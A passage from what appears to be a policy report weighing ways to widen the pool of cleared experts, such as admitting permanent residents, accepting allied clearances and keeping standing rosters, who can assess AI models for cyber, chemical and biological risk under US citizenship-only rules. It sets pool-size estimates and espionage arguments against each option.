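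Those conditions excluded every expert who could have been cleared but did not yet hold a clearance, and any self-taught hacker without a degree. NIST used a fast hiring procedure meant for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates", but that phrase describes whole occupations, so it is weak evidence about how many people applied for this post.

When there is a year to prepare, the main limits become how few experts have the rare skills needed and how many of them are willing to take part. A team of ten microbiologists would take 71% of the pool on the low estimate and 5% on the high one. Fields almost always have enough scientists in total. Even computer science, where the citizenship rule excludes a third of doctorate holders, has 20,900 citizens with American doctorates.

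### Admitting permanent residents

Letting permanent residents hold clearances is the simplest way to widen the rule, and NCSES counts them by field.

| Field of doctorate | Citizens | Permanent residents | Increase if admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbiological sciences | 14,450 | 700 | 5% |
| Chemistry except biochemistry | 59,550 | 6,450 | 11% |
| Nuclear engineering | 2,950 | 350 | 12% |
| Chemical engineering | 18,850 | 3,650 | 19% |
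| Computational biology and bioinformatics | 5,000 | 1,500 | 30% |
| Computer science | 20,900 | 7,350 | 35% |
| Computer engineering | 5,150 | 2,250 | 44% |

Computational biologists, who use software to study or design biological molecules, are closer to computer scientists than to microbiologists in their share of non-citizens. The listed duties of CAISSI's chemical and biological team include evaluating models that predict and design such molecules. Because of sampling error, the increase in this small field could be anywhere from 24% to 36%, but even the low end is far above the figure for microbiology.

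Under the earlier assumptions about skill and willingness, admitting permanent residents would raise the computer science pool from 21–314 people to 28–424. The chemistry pool would grow from 60–893 to 66–990, and the microbiology pool from 14–217 to 15–227.

A small rise in experts' willingness to do the work would have the same effect. If 10% of suitable experts would take the work now, recruiters would need to raise that share to 10.5% in microbiology, 11.1% in chemistry and 13.5% in computer science. Better pay or shorter commitments might achieve the increases in microbiology and chemistry without changing the clearance rules.

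Admitting permanent residents would enlarge the pool more among younger scientists. Across all fields, they would add 24% to the number of citizens who finished their doctorates in the past five years and 29% to the number who finished 6 to 10 years ago, compared with 12% overall. For a test that depends on current laboratory technique, the pool of assessors would therefore grow by about twice as much as the overall figure suggests.

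A smaller change would open only CAISI's unclassified work to permanent residents. The center may already have a partial way to do this. In December 2025 it invited AI experts to work with it as guest researchers or federal employees, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. The citizenship condition on the careers page refers to employment, so it may not cover guests.

### Exceptions for particular people

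The Limited Access Authorization already lets a few non-citizens with rare skills see information up to Secret for a single project, if no suitable citizen is available.

These limits make it awkward for AI testing. Inés, the Chilean chemist from earlier sections, could have used one as a permanent resident to help write a Secret chemistry benchmark, but she would have needed another for the next benchmark. She could not have applied for the cyber post, which required Top Secret access. If the task was ordinary organic chemistry, her sponsor would also have struggled to argue that no citizen was available, since nearly 16,000 organic chemists are citizens. That argument would be easier to make for someone who had helped to dismantle a foreign weapons program.

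Case-by-case exceptions could add almost as many useful people as a general change in the rule. Microbiology, chemistry and computer science together have 14,500 permanent residents with American doctorates. On the low assumptions about skill and willingness, about 15 of them could and would do the work, so 15 well-chosen authorizations would add them all. On the high assumptions the number is about 218, and approving each person separately would become slow. There seems to be no public count of current authorizations, so it is hard to tell whether agencies could handle either number.

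An agency could make the exception more useful by approving a person for a series of tests. This would cut the repeated paperwork but keep the individual check and the Secret ceiling.

### Accepting allied clearances

If the United States accepted British clearances for joint tests, a virologist with Developed Vetting could work on an American benchmark without a second investigation. American arms regulations already do something similar by allowing certain transfers of controlled data to foreign employees if the organization relies on a clearance from the host government, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains.

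The effect on numbers is very uncertain. The rough British estimates for university staff were 7 to 102 bioscientists, 2 to 28 chemists and 4 to 54 computing academics. Adding these to the American estimates would enlarge the pool by about half in biology, 3% in chemistry and almost a fifth in computing. The biology figure is much too high, because British "biosciences" covers far more than microbiology. On the earlier assumptions, the UK has about 6,800 bioscience academics who are UK nationals with ten years' residence. The US has 208,600 citizens with life science doctorates, so by that measure Britain would add about 3%. The British figure leaves out government laboratories, where many of the most suitable experts work, so the gain could be larger.

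Some British experts are also busy testing models for AISI, and accepting their clearances would not give them more time. The two countries might gain instead by sharing finished tests and results, so that they don't write the same questions twice. That depends on whether the White House framework allows American agencies or companies to share models with foreign governments. Conner listed this among the framework's open questions in October.

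### Clearing experts in advance

A standing roster of cleared experts would remove the wait at the start of each test. If the government cleared 30 people in each of the three fields and paid each for ten days a year, it would get 900 days of work, or about four full-time jobs. At the Software Engineering Institute's cost per person, this would cost about $760,000 a year, or 8% of CAISI's budget. Paying five times that rate, to compete with what AI companies pay senior researchers, would raise the cost to $3.8 million, or 38%. These figures exclude the cost of investigations and secure rooms.

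It is unclear whether 90 such people exist, because estimates of the pool vary widely. Thirty microbiologists would be twice the low estimate and 14% of the high one. Thirty people in computing would be more than the low estimate of 21 but less than a tenth of the high one.

Besides the ten days of work, roster members would have to report foreign travel and accept automatic checks all year, for a test that might not happen. Recruiters would probably find it easier to start with people who recently left cleared jobs, since they have been through vetting and know what the work involves.

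A US agency can legally sponsor someone for clearance only for a post that requires classified access. To clear people early, it would also have to create part-time posts for work that it expects but has not yet scheduled.

### Research centers as assessors

Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would avoid some of the wait for clearances by using institutions that already have cleared staff. Liu names MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, MITRE's national security center and a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, all of which have worked with the agencies that must create the classified cyber benchmarks. They would act as outside assessors, while cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision about each model. Liu accepts that this extra step would add time and expense, but considers it manageable because these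 institutions already have Defense Department contracts and secure facilities.

For cyber tests, the Software Engineering Institute could supply 35 people if we assume that just 5% of its 700 staff have the right skills and clearances. That is more than the low estimate for all citizens with computer science doctorates. Many of the institute's qualified staff may already have full schedules, so the gain might come from moving them between projects rather than adding anyone to the pool.

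The proposal would help much less with biology and chemistry, because it concerns the benchmarks in Executive Order 14409, which cover only cyber capabilities. A similar arrangement for pathogens would need laboratories with biologists on staff.

The federation's National AI Laboratory proposal argues that the existing centers are not enough and asks the Commerce Department to sponsor a new one. It argues that the Software Engineering Institute concentrates on defense and does not do the broad testing that Commerce needs. A small version of the new center would have dozens of researchers and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Recent centers took about 18 months to set up, twice the average wait for a contractor's Top Secret clearance, so a new center would be slower than a roster. But it could pay more than the civil service does. The proposal also notes that much of the security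 testing does not require classified information, so only part of the center's work would need clearances.

### Vetting foreign staff at AI companies

Khawam and Schnabel proposed in Just Security in July 2026 that companies judge foreign employees by their contacts and conduct instead of excluding them by nationality. They would adapt the technology control plan, a written procedure that defense contractors and universities use to decide who may see export-controlled material and under what conditions. An AI company would also record employees' prompts to unreleased models and the models' outputs, because a model can generate controlled information that is not in any file.

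The depth of the check would depend on the person's access. Most employees would be checked only for immigration status and against government watch lists. Anyone who runs weapons-related or cyber evaluations would also have to answer questions about regular travel to certain countries, and about business interests and continuing contacts there. The few people able to copy a model's underlying files or switch off its safeguards would be vetted under standards close to the government's clearance guidelines.

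California law could make it harder for companies to vet their employees. A company that hires an investigator to check an employee may have to disclose what the inquiry covers and let the employee ask for a copy of the report, which is a problem if the report concerns a foreign intelligence service. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive part and send the company only a recommendation. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from June 2026, lists personnel vetting among the kinds of help agencies may offer AI companies.

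They support their argument with an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the US in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. That figure shows how much AI companies depend on immigrants, but it overstates the effect of export controls, which do not apply to immigrants who have become citizens or permanent residents. It also covers people who build AI, not the virologists and chemists who test it for weapons risk. Export controls would affect the temporary residents, who number 2,800 in computer science, 3,150 in chemistry and 450 in microbiology. Risk-based vetting would enlarge the pool of experts a company could use by at most 10% in computer science, 5% in chemistry and 3% in microbiology.

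The proposal therefore matters more for keeping engineers at AI companies than for finding weapons experts. It would not open classified tests to anyone, because a company's own vetting does not give access to government secrets.

Simon (2026) favors a similar line between ordinary and sensitive work. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, Simon argues that broad exclusion by nationality reduces American research capacity and encourages China to develop its own. Simon would keep teaching and basic research open and tighten controls in clearly defined sensitive areas. Those areas would surely include weapons-relevant assessment, so the brief gives little support for opening classified tests.

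The White House has also changed its tone on foreign scientists. Its August 2026 science strategy promises to attract and keep "top-tier global talent" in fields that matter for national security, whereas the previous year's National Security Strategy said such talent undercut American workers, according to Graham's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026). But new recruits would take a long time to affect classified work, because immigrants who earn American doctorates usually naturalize more than five years after graduating. A student who arrives in 2027 might not be able to apply for a clearance until about 2040.

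### The case for citizens only

Supporters of a citizens-only rule can point first to espionage. The head of the intelligence firm Strider said foreign governments target large technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries (Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). An insider with lawful access can steal secrets without breaking any security system. A US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China, in what the Justice Department describes as the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

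Another government can also pressure a non-citizen by threatening to cancel their passport or refuse to let their relatives travel, and a non-citizen who returns home with a secret may be beyond the reach of American courts. Naturalized citizens can face some of the same pressures, but they have made a lasting legal commitment to the United States.

However, Ding's case does not show that the rule for classified tests works, because he stole from a private company that could hire people of any nationality. The spies described earlier, Chi Mak and Robert Hanssen, were both US citizens. A citizenship rule removes one source of risk, but adjudicators still have to find the others.

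The second argument is that a stolen military plan loses much of its value when the plan changes, but a method for making a pathogen spread better stays dangerous, and anyone who obtains it can pass it on. This is a strong reason to let as few people as possible see such material, but a weaker reason to restrict citizenship, because the number of people who see a secret depends on the size of the testing team, not the size of the pool it is drawn from.

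Suppose, as an invented example, that each cleared citizen has a 0.1% chance of leaking a test's contents. A team of ten then has a 1.0% chance of a leak. Replacing one member with a non-citizen who is five times as likely to leak raises the chance to 1.4%, the same as adding four more citizens to the team. The extra risk may be worth taking if the non-citizen is the only person who can tell whether a model's advice would work, but not if a citizen could do the job as well.

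Supporters can also point out that the law bars agencies from giving Restricted Data to foreign testers to save time, and that companies face similar limits. Khawam and Schnabel acknowledge that a company can't always predict whether a model's output will fall under the Commerce Department's rules or the stricter arms regulations. Under the arms regulations, the government's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. A test designed to draw weapons information out of a model makes such output more likely. They conclude that companies may have to keep some employees out of certain chemical, biological and nuclear evaluations, though not away from the models altogether.

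Based on these figures, the citizens-only rule is easiest to defend in microbiology, where admitting every permanent resident would add 5% to the pool and a leak could do lasting harm. If the figures for computer scientists also hold for cybersecurity experts, the rule is hardest to defend in cybersecurity. Secrets in that field also tend to lose their value sooner, because a software company can fix a flaw after someone reveals it. But methods of attack stay useful longer than individual flaws, so some cyber benchmarks would stay sensitive for years.

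Computational biology has both problems. Non-citizens make up 31% of its employed doctorate holders, and a leaked design method could not be taken back. A few individual authorizations at Secret level would probably suit this field better than a complete ban or a general change to the rule, provided an agency could show it had looked for a citizen first.
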